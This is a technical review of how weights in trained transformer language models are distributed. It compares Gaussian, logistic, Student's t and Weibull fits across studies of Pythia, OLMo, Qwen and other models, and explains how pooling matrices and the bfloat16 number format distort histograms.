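# How weights and activations are distributed in trained language models, and what the distributions reveal

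## What is a weight distribution, and how is it read?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's weights are the numbers that multiply the signals passing through the network. Training adjusts these weights, and they hold what the model has learned. Even small research models have tens of millions of weights, too many to inspect one by one. A weight distribution summarizes them by showing what share are close to zero, what share have moderate values, and how rare very large values are.

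Researchers were interested in the shape of weight distributions long before large language models existed. In *Do Backpropagation trained neural networks have normal weight distributions?*, Bellido and Fiesler (1993) asked whether the weights of networks trained by backpropagation, which is still used to compute weight updates, follow a normal distribution (the bell-shaped Gaussian curve). For a modern model, the question needs some care because the model has many matrices with different functions, and because the same weights look quite different depending on how they are plotted.

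### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture as a running sum. An embedding matrix holds one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The token's residual stream starts as that row, and every later block adds its output to this vector. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities.

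Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens, and does so through several heads working in parallel, each with its own query, key, value and output matrices. If $x_i$ is the residual vector at position $i$, one head computes

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O ,$$

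where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The query and key matrices thus determine which earlier tokens count, and the value and output matrices determine what passes from them. Much of the literature uses the name "attention weights" for the coefficients $a_{ij}$. They change with the text, so in the vocabulary used here they are activations.

The feed-forward block computes $g(xW_{\mathrm{in}})W_{\mathrm{out}}$ separately for each token, where $g$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number individually. Each number $g$ outputs is the activation of one hidden neuron. That neuron has a column of incoming weights in $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ and a row of outgoing weights in $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, which together make up a feed-forward channel. Newer models such as LLaMA-3, Mistral and Qwen have two input matrices (gate and up) and one output matrix (down). Feed-forward blocks hold most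 of a model's weights. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of research models, and in the one with 6.9 billion weights, the feed-forward matrices hold about two thirds of the weights outside the embedding and unembedding.

Before each block, the model also rescales the residual vector. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, while RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 2, only divides by the root mean square. In both cases, the model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Each layer has only a few thousand gains, and they usually start at 1 instead of at random values around zero, so they need a separate histogram. They also make the other histograms a little harder to interpret, because folding the gains into the matrix that follows changes its entries but, as Ferrando and colleagues note, not the model's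 output.

All of these weights stay fixed once training ends, so a histogram of them counts every one and is the same for anyone who downloads the file. The network computes new activations for every token it processes, so an activation histogram shows only a sample. Its shape depends on the text, the layer, and whether one collects a single coordinate over many tokens or all coordinates of one token.

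### Variance, kurtosis and three reference curves

Two numbers do much of the work in describing a distribution. The variance $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance from the mean $\mu$, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of a weight when the mean is near zero. Kurtosis describes the shape once size is out of the picture:

$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{E\left[(w-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4}.$$

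Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the weights' distances from their mean, measured in standard deviations. A weight half a standard deviation from the mean adds about 0.06 to the sum being averaged, and a weight ten standard deviations away adds 10,000. Kurtosis therefore measures the tails of the distribution, and the old description of it as "peakedness" is a mistake. Many papers subtract 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, and report the result as excess kurtosis.

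Three symmetric curves often serve as references. The table gives each curve's density for mean zero and the number of weights expected to lie more than four standard deviations from zero in a million-entry matrix.

| Distribution | Density | Variance | Kurtosis | Beyond 4σ, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$ | $\sigma^2$ | 3 | about 63 |
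| Logistic | $\frac{e^{-x/s}}{s\,(1+e^{-x/s})^2}$ | $\pi^2 s^2/3$ | 4.2 | about 1,400 |
| Laplace | $\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-\lvert x\rvert/b}$ | $2b^2$ | 6 | about 3,500 |

The Gaussian has a rounded top, and its density falls by a larger factor with each equal step away from zero. The Laplace has a sharp point at zero, and its density falls by the same factor with each step. The logistic has a rounded top like the Gaussian's, but far from zero its density falls by a nearly constant factor, like the Laplace's. The logistic and the Gaussian are hard to tell apart on an ordinary plot, though the logistic has over twenty times as many weights beyond four standard deviations.

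Kurtosis can be misleading for trained networks because a single extreme weight can change it greatly. If one of a million Gaussian weights is moved to fifty standard deviations from the mean, it adds 50⁴ divided by a million, or 6.25, and raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 9. Kurtosis alone cannot distinguish this matrix from one whose whole distribution has broader tails than a Laplace. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, found this problem in 475 feed-forward matrices from trained models. The standard deviation of their excess kurtosis was 231% of its mean, while a measure of the distribution's middle varied by 0.6%, so most of the variation between matrices came from the extremes.

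### Four views of the same matrix

The simplest view of a weight distribution is a histogram, which divides the range of values into bins and counts the weights in each. It shows the centre, the width and the rough shape of the main body, but not which row, column or neuron a weight belongs to. It also shows the weights that are largest and smallest in magnitude poorly. A bar holding a single weight is invisible beside one holding a hundred thousand, and weights of 0.001 and 0.00001 usually fall in the same central bin.

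Small weights are easier to see in a histogram of log magnitudes, which counts values of $\log_{10}\lvert w\rvert$ and so gives each factor of ten the same width. This plot discards the sign of each weight, but it spreads the crowded central bin over several decades, so a secondary population of very small weights appears as a shoulder or a separate hump. Even a perfect Gaussian looks lopsided on this axis. It peaks at one standard deviation, drops steeply on the right, and has a long slope on the left, where each decade holds a tenth as many weights as the decade above it. About 0.8% of Gaussian weights are smaller than a hundredth of a standard deviation, and 0.08% are smaller than a thousandth. Weights are gathering near zero only if there are more of them than this slope, which chance alone produces, would predict.

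The quantile-quantile plot, or Q-Q plot, is designed to show the tails. One sorts the weights and plots each against the value of the same rank in a reference distribution, normally a standard Gaussian. If the reference fits, the points form a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the weights. Heavy tails bend the line upward on the right and downward on the left. For example, the hundredth-largest of a million weights should be near 3.7 standard deviations in a Gaussian matrix and near 6.0 in a Laplace one. The plot shows less detail near zero because half of the weights fall between −0.67 and 0.67 on the horizontal axis.

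Ding summarizes the shape of each weight matrix with one number, the slope of a line fitted to a relative of the Q-Q plot. The plot is based on the Weibull distribution, a two-parameter family for positive numbers in which the share of magnitudes above $x$ is $e^{-(x/\lambda)^k}$. If $F$ is the share of weights with magnitude below $x$, plotting $\ln(-\ln(1-F))$ against $\ln x$ gives a straight line of slope $k$ for Weibull data. A smaller $k$ means a more spread-out body. Ding leaves the smallest and largest tenths of the magnitudes out of each fit, because the plot is noisiest there or a few outliers could tilt the line. Gaussian weights do not follow a Weibull exactly, but their plot is nearly straight, with a fitted slope of 1.205 after this trimming and 1.151 with all the data. Values of $k$ are therefore comparable only between fits that trim the same fractions. Because the fit excludes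 the largest magnitudes, $k$ does not describe the extreme tail.

Singular values are a different kind of view, since they depend on how the entries are arranged. A matrix acts on a vector by stretching it along certain perpendicular directions, and the singular values are the stretching factors. Two tiny matrices make the contrast plain:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

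$A$ and $B$ both have two ones and two zeros, so their histograms, log-magnitude histograms and Q-Q plots are identical. But $A$ leaves every vector unchanged and has singular values 1 and 1, while $B$ flattens the plane onto a line and has singular values √2 and 0. The squared singular values of any matrix have the same sum as its squared entries, so they add up to 2 for both matrices. The histogram determines that sum but not the rest of the spectrum. For a large matrix of independent random entries, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the expected spectrum, much as the Gaussian curve gives the expected histogram of the entries.

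Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs, but not which inputs it stretches or where the results point. They also don't reveal individual entries, which is sometimes an advantage. In an attention head, only the product $W_V W_O$ affects the output, so one could rotate the columns of $W_V$ and undo the rotation in $W_O$ without changing the model. This would change the histogram of entries but not the singular values. Ferrando and colleagues make the same point for a simple network of two matrices, and add that a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, like the one in the feed-forward block, removes this freedom. A histogram of feed-forward weights is therefore less arbitrary in this respect than a histogram of value weights. Neither histogram determines what a matrix does, since, as Ding explicitly notes, two matrices with the same entry distribution can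 implement different functions.

### How pooling makes tails

A more ordinary source of error is the choice of which weights go into one histogram. Suppose two matrices of equal size have purely Gaussian entries with mean zero, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with standard deviation 2. The variance of the combined set is the average of 1 and 4, which is 2.5. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is $3\sigma^4$, so the two matrices contribute 3 and 48, and the average is 25.5. The kurtosis of the pool is then

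$$\frac{25.5}{2.5^2} \approx 4.1 .$$

This kurtosis is close to that of a logistic distribution. A curve fitted to the pooled histogram would therefore show heavier-than-Gaussian tails, even though the weights in each of the two matrices are Gaussian. The same calculation gives a kurtosis of $3\,\overline{\sigma^4}/(\overline{\sigma^2})^2$ for any mixture of centred Gaussians, where the bars denote averages over the weights. This exceeds the Gaussian value of 3 whenever the standard deviations differ.

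Real models come close to the textbook case. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, the feed-forward input matrices start out with a standard deviation 1.9 times that of the feed-forward and attention output matrices. By the formula, pooling all of these matrices again gives a kurtosis of about 4.1. Ding fitted the same pool after one training step and got a slope of 1.153, compared with 1.205 for the matrices fitted separately, though each matrix was still practically Gaussian. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the standard deviations of the two kinds of feed-forward matrix initially differ by a factor of 8, which brings their pooled kurtosis to 5.8, nearly that of a Laplace distribution.

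Fitting each matrix separately removes most of the problem of pooling weights with different scales, but not all of it. Pythia stores a layer's query, key and value weights in one fused matrix, so a histogram of that matrix pools three sets of weights. Channels within a matrix can also differ in scale. When they do, the heavy tail is a real property of the matrix, and measuring kurtosis within each channel helps explain it. If the kurtosis drops toward 3, the tail came from differences in scale between channels.

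### Initialization as the baseline

Before training, the software usually fills each weight matrix with independent Gaussian draws that have mean zero and a standard deviation that depends on the kind of matrix. The smaller Pythia models use a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(5d)}$ for matrices on the input side of a block and $2/(L\sqrt{d})$ for those on the output side, where $L$ is the number of layers. With $d = 512$ and $L = 6$, these are 0.028 and 0.015. A freshly initialized matrix therefore has a known histogram, with kurtosis 3 up to sampling noise, and departures from it in the trained matrix come from training.

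For most published models this baseline has to be inferred, because their developers release only the finished weights. Ding, for instance, had to rely on the documented recipe for Qwen2.5-14B. For Pythia, Biderman and colleagues saved the starting weights as well. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, on the same text in the same order, and published 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, lists them on its *pythia 70m* page as step 0, ten early steps that double from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Anyone can download each checkpoint as a separate branch. The *pythia 160m seed1* page documents further runs with other random seeds, also from step 0, which help separate the regular effects of training from the chance effects of a single seed.

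The recorded starting weights match the initialization recipe. Ding's fits to individual matrices at step 0, in five of the eight model sizes, gave slopes of 1.205 with a spread of 0.001, as expected for Gaussian weights. A more flexible family of curves, fitted to 128 matrices of the 6.9-billion-weight model after one training step, gave a tail exponent of 1.997, compared with exactly 2 for a Gaussian.

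With checkpoints from both ends of a run, one can also measure how far the weights moved during training, which histograms cannot show. A matrix can have the same entry distribution at step 0 and at step 143,000 even though every weight in it has changed, so a bell-shaped histogram after training is not evidence that the weights stayed near their random starting values. To measure the change, one subtracts the initial matrix from the final one entry by entry and compares the size of the difference, $\lVert W_{\mathrm{final}} - W_0\rVert_F$ (the square root of the summed squares), with the size of $W_0$. A ratio near zero would mean that the final weights are largely the initial ones, and a ratio above 1 would mean that training moved the matrix by more than its initial size.

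## What shape do the individual weights take?

On an ordinary histogram, almost any weight matrix from a trained language model looks like a symmetric bell curve with one peak at zero. Papers published since 2023 variously describe the distribution as Gaussian, logistic, Student's t, or not matching any standard distribution. On the best current evidence, the middle of a typical feed-forward matrix's distribution is very close to Gaussian, but its extreme tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. Query and key matrices depart from the Gaussian shape even in the middle.

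### Early histograms of GPT-2 and Pythia

*Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, corrected the company's earlier survey of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which had called the weights nearly Gaussian. A reader had objected that the histograms had sharper peaks and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Conjecture fitted Gaussian and logistic curves, agreed with the reader, and concluded that the distributions were somewhere between the two.

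To find out when the shape changes, the company plotted the weights of several Pythia models at 142 checkpoints, one every thousand steps. In every model size it examined, the fused query-key-value matrices began Gaussian and switched rather suddenly to a logistic shape at about step 20,000 of 140,000. The feed-forward matrices made the same switch within the first few thousand steps. The attention output matrices stayed mostly Gaussian throughout training, and their largest weights remained fairly small.

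Conjecture also drew Q-Q plots, which do not quite match the histograms. For the feed-forward matrices, the plots start out straight and then slowly bend at the ends as outliers appear. Conjecture described the bulk of the weights as mostly Gaussian and the tails as heavier than a logistic distribution's. A power law also fitted poorly, and Conjecture concluded that no single distribution described the weights well. A Gaussian bulk with a few extreme weights differs from a logistic distribution, whose peak is about 14% higher than that of a Gaussian with the same variance. The study therefore describes the same feed-forward weights in two different ways, and because it did not measure their distance from each curve, readers have only the plots to choose between them.

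### Student's t

A year later, engineers had a practical reason to care about the exact curve. Four-bit quantization, a way of shrinking a model, stores each weight as one of only 16 values, and it loses the least accuracy when those values lie where the weights are. A popular format called NF4 places them on the assumption that weights are Gaussian. Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Students*, checked that assumption on about thirty networks by fitting each layer with a Gaussian and with Student's t-distribution, whose density in standard units is proportional to

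$$(1+t^2/\nu)^{-(\nu+1)/2} .$$

The parameter $\nu$, called the number of degrees of freedom, sets how heavy the tails are. As $\nu$ grows, the curve approaches a Gaussian. The kurtosis is 9 at $\nu=5$ and infinite at $\nu=4$ or below.

Dotzel and colleagues compared the t-distribution and Gaussian fits for each layer by their Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fit. The t-distribution fit better in most models. Averaged over layers, $\nu$ was 6.8 for LLaMA2-7B, 6.7 for OPT-1B and 7.3 for Yi-6B, but only 2.0 for GPT-2 and 1.7 for Mistral-7B. The Gaussian fit better for BLOOM-7B and BERT, where $\nu$ averaged 10.1 and 13.1. The team considered a distribution normal above roughly $\nu=10$. They then built a four-bit format for $\nu=5$, which raised the average accuracy of LLaMA2-7B by 0.76% over NF4 but did not help every model on every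 task.

These fits are good evidence against an exact Gaussian but weaker evidence for a t-distribution in particular, because the t has an extra adjustable parameter and includes the Gaussian as its limit. Mixing Gaussians that have the same mean and suitably varied variances also produces a t-distribution, so a matrix whose heads or channels differ in variance can resemble one even if each part is Gaussian.

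The averages also hide differences between types of matrix. In OPT-125M, the only model with a breakdown by matrix type, $\nu$ was 13.8 for value matrices, between 9 and 10 for query, key and feed-forward input matrices, and 5.7 for feed-forward output matrices. The published table's rows for BLOOM-560M and Falcon-7B are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.

### The case for a Gaussian

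Si, Jiang and Shen (2025) make the strongest claim for a Gaussian shape in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*. They examined nine language, vision and multimodal models and concluded that the weights "truly follow a Gaussian distribution". In each matrix, they discarded every weight more than three standard deviations from the mean, then measured the kurtosis of the rest. The models' average kurtosis ranged from 2.83 to 3.33, which they judged close enough to the Gaussian value of 3.

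After such a cut, 3 is no longer the kurtosis to expect from a Gaussian. The cut removes the outermost 0.27% of a true Gaussian's values, and the remainder has a kurtosis of 2.83. A logistic distribution cut the same way has a kurtosis of 3.24, which is also close to 3. The table compares the results for the six language and multimodal models with the values expected from three known distributions.

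| Model or curve | Share within 3σ | Kurtosis after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (calculated) | 99.73% | 2.83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 99.73% | 2.83 |
| LLaMA-7B | 99.51% | 3.02 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99.49% | 3.06 |
| Ovis1.6 | 99.40% | 3.10 |
| Idefics3-8B | 99.39% | 3.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.36% | 3.27 |
| Logistic (calculated) | 99.14% | 3.24 |
| Laplace (calculated) | 98.56% | 3.91 |

Compared with the right reference, the weights of five of the six models that Si and colleagues measured fall between a Gaussian and a logistic distribution or match the logistic. Conjecture had found much the same for GPT-2. The exception is LLaVA-NeXT, which has a kurtosis of 2.83 with a standard deviation across matrices that rounds to 0.00. A freshly initialized network would give the same figures, so this result is worth checking. In Qwen2.5-32B, the standard deviation is 1.32, which suggests that a minority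 of matrices have a very different shape.

A histogram can't show whether weights are independent, because it would look the same if all the entries were sorted from smallest to largest. It therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the weights are independent draws from one Gaussian.

Other researchers have assumed a Gaussian for convenience. Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues (2024) did so in *Spectra* to calculate the entropy of weights in models with 99 million to 3.9 billion weights. Entropy then depends only on the standard deviation, so the lower entropy they found in larger models shows that the weights were smaller but does not test the shape of their distribution.

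Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*, looked at plots before assuming normality, but the plots could not have shown heavy tails. They pooled all matrices of one type across a model's layers, drew 2,000 values at random and judged the curve by eye. Among 2,000 weights, a Gaussian would usually put none beyond four standard deviations and a logistic distribution would put about three, which are practically invisible on a density plot. Their main proposal was to identify model families by the standard deviations of their matrices, which works equally well if the weights are not Gaussian. They also noticed that in LLaMA 3.2-1B the query, key, value and output weights had markedly different distributions, while the three kinds of feed-forward weights looked alike.

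### Measuring the body one matrix at a time

That contrast between attention and feed-forward weights is the main result of Ding's 2026 study, which fitted each matrix separately and compared the fits with a calculated reference. It covers twelve released models from seven families: five sizes of Pythia, OLMo-1, OLMo-2, LLaMA-3, Mistral, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Qwen3. The models have between 70 million and 14 billion weights. Where developers disclosed the amount of training text, it ranges from 300 billion to 36 trillion tokens.

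The number to compare is the Weibull slope $k$, fitted to the middle 80% of the magnitudes in a matrix. Its reference value comes from working out what the fit would return for perfectly Gaussian weights. In that case, a share $F$ of the magnitudes lies below $\sigma\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(F)$, where erf is the error function, the integral behind the bell curve. On the Weibull plot, the horizontal coordinate is then $\ln\sigma + g(F)$ with $g(F)=\ln(\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(F))$, and the vertical coordinate is $Y(F)=\ln(-\ln(1-F))$. The least-squares slope over the middle 80% is

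$$k_0=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)}\approx 1.205, \qquad F \text{ uniform on } [0.1,\,0.9].$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ only shifts the plot sideways, so every Gaussian matrix has the same slope. The same calculation works for other distributions, so we can use $k$ to compare the competing proposals. For a Laplace distribution, $k$ is exactly 1, because its magnitudes follow a Weibull distribution with that slope. The next table lists the calculated values alongside Ding's measurements, which are given as ranges of model medians.

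| Curve or group of matrices | Slope $k$ |
|---|---|
| Gaussian (calculated) | 1.205 |
| Feed-forward matrices, all twelve models | 1.186–1.204 |
| Student's t, ν = 10 (calculated) | 1.18 |
| Logistic (calculated) | 1.16 |
| Student's t, ν = 5 (calculated) | 1.15 |
| Fused query-key-value matrices, Pythia | 1.05–1.18 |
| Query and key matrices, grouped-query models | 1.10–1.16 |
| Student's t, ν = 2 (calculated) | 1.05 |
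| Laplace (calculated) | 1 |
| Query and key matrices, OLMo-1 and OLMo-2 | 0.76–0.99 |

The feed-forward medians all differ by less than 2%, even though the typical size of the weights varies nearly tenfold between families. They lie slightly below the Gaussian reference and clearly above the logistic. They also lie above the value for a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, so the middle of these matrices would count as normal under Dotzel and colleagues' cutoff. A few matrices in the early layers of the larger Qwen models are exceptions because they contain a second group of very small weights.

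The amount of trimming has little effect on how the weights compare with a Gaussian. When Ding fitted the full distribution instead of the middle 80%, the median feed-forward slope dropped from 1.195 to 1.143, and the Gaussian reference dropped by almost the same amount, from 1.205 to 1.151. With either choice, the slope of a typical feed-forward matrix is 0.5% to 0.7% below the Gaussian reference for the same window.

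### Does a Weibull fit mean the weights are Weibull?

Ding chose the Weibull family after comparing it with two other two-parameter distributions for positive numbers, the gamma and the lognormal, on 1,220 matrices from six of the models. For each matrix, he fitted all three distributions to the middle 80% of weight magnitudes by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed magnitudes most probable. He then scored each fit by how probable it made those magnitudes and by how well it predicted the 99th percentile, which the fit had not used.

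The Weibull did best on the first test in all 475 feed-forward matrices outside the flagged Qwen layers, in 98% of value and output matrices, and in 92% of query and key matrices from grouped-query models. The gamma was a close second inside the window, but the gap widened in the second test. For feed-forward matrices, the Weibull's typical error at the 99th percentile was about 26%, compared with 45% for the gamma, while the lognormal was wrong by a factor of nearly six.

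Ding also ran the comparison on 128 Pythia matrices after a single training step, when the weights were still practically Gaussian, and the Weibull distribution again fit better than the gamma and lognormal every time. The better fit therefore cannot distinguish a Weibull distribution from a Gaussian. Ding did not fit the trained matrices with logistic or t-distributions, or with the half-normal distribution that Gaussian magnitudes follow. The Weibull slope is best understood as a measure of how close the weights in feed-forward matrices are to Gaussian.

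The same data suggest that the 99th percentile of trained feed-forward matrices is only about 3% or 4% further out, relative to the body, than a Gaussian's. The Weibull overestimates the 99th percentile by about 30% when fitted to the middle of a nearly Gaussian matrix, and by about 26% when fitted to the middle of a trained feed-forward matrix. The large departures from a Gaussian occur among much rarer weights. In the eight models for which Ding had the data, the largest weight in a typical block was 7 to 28 times the 99th percentile, compared with about two times in a Gaussian matrix with ten million entries.

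### Query and key matrices

How far the query and key matrices depart from a Gaussian depends on the model, so no single description fits "the weights" of all models. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own query and key matrices. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head, four to one in LLaMA-3 and Mistral and seven to one in Qwen2.5-7B. The grouped-query models have query and key medians of 1.10 to 1.16, consistent with a logistic or heavier-tailed distribution. The two OLMo models use multi-head attention with separately stored matrices, and their medians of 0.76 to 0.99 indicate heavier tails than a Laplace distribution has. The lowest single value was 0.25, for a key matrix in the third block of OLMo-2.

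A low slope means that the magnitudes are spread over a wider range of scales, which can result from an excess of tiny weights or of large ones. In the OLMo models, both contribute. In Ding's comparison, only the flagged Qwen feed-forward matrices were harder to fit than the 64 query and key matrices from OLMo-2. The Weibull fit best for 62% of these OLMo-2 matrices and the gamma for 34%, but all three curves were typically off by a factor of 60 or more for the smallest 1% of magnitudes. For these matrices, $k$ can indicate that the distribution's shape has changed, but it reveals little about the new shape.

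The evidence that grouped-query attention keeps the weights closer to Gaussian is thin. The multi-head group consists of two models from one developer, and they differ from the others in training data, normalization and training recipe as well as in attention. Ding notes that a real test would require training the same model twice, once with each kind of attention. If grouped-query attention does have this effect, it may be because a shared key head has less freedom to specialize.

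Pythia also uses multi-head attention, but it stores query, key and value weights in one fused matrix, so a single fit covers all three and the result doesn't resolve the question. These fused matrices depart most in the smallest Pythia model and least in the larger ones. The departure is roughly in line with the product of training steps, peak learning rate and weight decay (the steady shrinking of weights during training). But model size and learning rate change together across the family, so the pattern does not identify a cause.

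Differences between heads may account for part of the departure. *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post still marked as work in progress, splits the query and key matrices of fourteen models into separate heads. In the smallest GPT-2, each head has about 49,000 query weights, all drawn from the same Gaussian at initialization. After training, the heads have visibly different widths. Some remain well described by a Gaussian, and others have heavier tails. Pooling heads of different widths would lower $k$ for the whole matrix even if every head were Gaussian. It is unknown how much of the departure Ding reports can be explained this way, particularly because the fourteen models include neither of the OLMo models.

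The post also multiplies each head's query and key matrices together, because their product determines which tokens attend to which. For random Gaussian matrices of realistic size, the entries of the product are almost exactly Gaussian, because each is a sum of many independent terms. In trained models, the product has much heavier tails than either factor. In the first layer of GPT-2, these tails are also lopsided, with some heads having more extreme negative entries than positive ones. Two matrices that each look nearly Gaussian can therefore have a product that does not, because of a relationship between them that their separate histograms don't show.

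### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they included different weights. Ding's fit leaves out the largest tenth of the magnitudes, which in a Gaussian matrix begins at 1.64 standard deviations. Si and colleagues left out everything beyond three standard deviations. Conjecture's histograms and Q-Q plots include all the weights, as do the t-distribution fits. A matrix can have both a Gaussian body and very heavy tails, so researchers who measure different portions of it will describe it differently without either being wrong.

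Pooling accounts for some of the rest. Averaging $\nu$ over a whole model combines feed-forward matrices with query and key matrices, whose weight distributions have different shapes. Combining one type of matrix across all layers, as Ye and colleagues did, also makes the tails heavier if the layers differ in scale.

Conjecture and Ding both studied the Pythia family, so their results can be compared more closely. Both found that the attention output matrices stay near Gaussian and the fused query-key-value matrices do not. They disagree on the feed-forward matrices. Conjecture saw these turn logistic within a few thousand steps, but when Ding fitted them at steps 0, 1, 1,000, 10,000 and 143,000, the medians stayed close to 1.20 instead of falling to the logistic value of 1.16.

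Outliers could explain the sharp peaks Conjecture saw. In the smallest Pythia model, Ding found that by step 5,000 a single weight had grown to ten times the 99th percentile. If a histogram's horizontal axis stretches to include such a weight, the rest of the distribution shrinks into a narrow spike, whatever its actual shape. This explanation would also fit Conjecture's observation that the attention output matrices, which looked Gaussian, had the smallest outliers. It is still speculative, and the two studies may not have used the same training runs, since Conjecture worked from 142 checkpoints per model and the current release has 154.

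The results for Mistral-7B are harder to reconcile. Dotzel and colleagues reported an average $\nu$ of 1.7 for its weights and showed a feed-forward matrix that a Gaussian fits badly at both the peak and the tails. A t-distribution with that $\nu$ would have a slope of at most 1.05 in Ding's fit, yet Ding's median for Mistral's feed-forward matrices is at least 1.186. Trimming cannot explain the gap, because such a distribution is already far from Gaussian within the middle 80%. Ding's value is more trustworthy for the body of the distribution, because he fitted each matrix separately and checked the method on weights known to be Gaussian. Fitting Gaussian, logistic and t-distributions to the same individual Mistral matrices, with the tails included, would show which account is right.

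## When do weights gather near zero or at other preferred values?

The curves compared so far all have a single peak at zero, so in one sense every trained matrix gathers its weights there. Researchers have documented only a few cases where some weights form a separate group, with a typical value or magnitude different from that of the main body. The best-supported case is in the early feed-forward blocks of the larger Qwen models. In one of these blocks, about a quarter of the neurons have weights ten times smaller than the rest. In the smallest Pythia models, the unembedding weights split late in training into a positive and a negative group, and the evidence suggests that the models get worse as this happens.

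### A peak at zero and a group near zero

Suppose a matrix contains two Gaussian groups of weights, both centred on zero. One has a standard deviation of 0.01 and holds 73.4% of the weights, and the other has a standard deviation of 0.001 and holds 26.6%. On an ordinary histogram, the two groups form a single peak 4.6 times as tall as the wide group's peak alone. The plot looks the same as one from a matrix with a sharply peaked, heavy-tailed distribution.

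A histogram of log magnitudes separates the groups. If $f$ is the density of the magnitudes $\lvert w\rvert$, the density of $u=\log_{10}\lvert w\rvert$ is

$$h(u) = \ln(10)\,\lvert w\rvert\, f(\lvert w\rvert).$$

The factor $\lvert w\rvert$ cancels the pile-up at zero, which leaves one hump for each typical magnitude. In the example, the humps are near 0.0013 and 0.01, with a shallow valley near 0.0024. If the small group held only 10% of the weights, the valley would disappear and the group would appear as a shoulder on the left of the main hump. A shoulder is weaker evidence of two groups than a second hump is, because a single skewed distribution can also have a shoulder.

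Hartigan's dip test puts a number on the valley. A distribution with one peak has a cumulative curve that bends upward until the peak and downward after it. The dip is the distance between the observed cumulative curve $F$ and the closest curve $G$ of that kind:

$$D=\min_{G\ \text{one-peaked}}\ \max_x\ \lvert F(x)-G(x)\rvert .$$

The p-value comes from comparing $D$ with the dips of equally large samples from a flat distribution, the borderline case of having one peak. The result depends on the axis. The signed weights in the example would appear to have one peak, so the test has to use log magnitudes. The test also misses shoulders, since a distribution with a shoulder still has only one peak.

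### How the number format shapes a histogram

Another source of apparent preferred values is the file format. Most current models store their weights in bfloat16, which gives each weight one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits $e$ and seven mantissa bits $m$. The stored value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1+\frac{m}{128}\right).$$

The exponent picks a range between two neighbouring powers of two, and the mantissa picks one of 128 evenly spaced values within it. The spacing is about 0.00006 near 0.01 and about 0.000008 near 0.001. A histogram with bins narrower than the spacing shows spikes and gaps that come from the number format, not from the underlying distribution of the weights. Even when that distribution is Gaussian, up to 0.38% of the weights can share a single stored magnitude.

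Work on compressing model files has produced a subtler version of the same confusion. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) measured the Shannon entropy of each part of the format, which is the average number of bits an ideal code would need to store it. In recent models such as Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, the sign and mantissa needed nearly all the bits they occupy, but the exponent needed only about 2.6 of its 8. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred. *ZipServ* (2026) reports a similar 2.57 to 2.74 bits, and found that the seven most common exponents covered over 95% of the weights. Across 3,875 matrices from four model families, the common exponents were also consecutive.

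An exponent is the base-2 logarithm of a weight's magnitude, rounded down to a whole number, so counting exponents gives a coarse histogram of log-magnitudes. Any distribution with one typical scale puts most of its values in a few neighbouring bins, so these numbers don't show that weights cluster at a few preferred values. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated in *LCT* that a standard Gaussian stored in bfloat16 has an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits, and a Laplace distribution 2.832. By the same arithmetic, the seven most common exponents of a Gaussian cover about 97.5% of its values. The count of 40 exponents is also ordinary, since among seven billion Gaussian draws the smallest magnitude should be around 2⁻³² standard deviations and the largest around 6, a span of about 36 powers of two.

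Low exponent entropy is therefore not evidence of clustering, and a secondary population would increase it. In the example with two groups, the exponent entropy is about 3.0 bits, half a bit more than for a single Gaussian. Low entropy is not evidence of heavy tails either. *Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates* (2026) credits the developers of ECF8, another compression format, with showing that heavy-tailed weights lead to exponent entropies of 2 to 3 bits. But a Gaussian's exponent entropy is also in that range, and a Laplace distribution's is higher than the Gaussian's because its magnitudes are more spread out.

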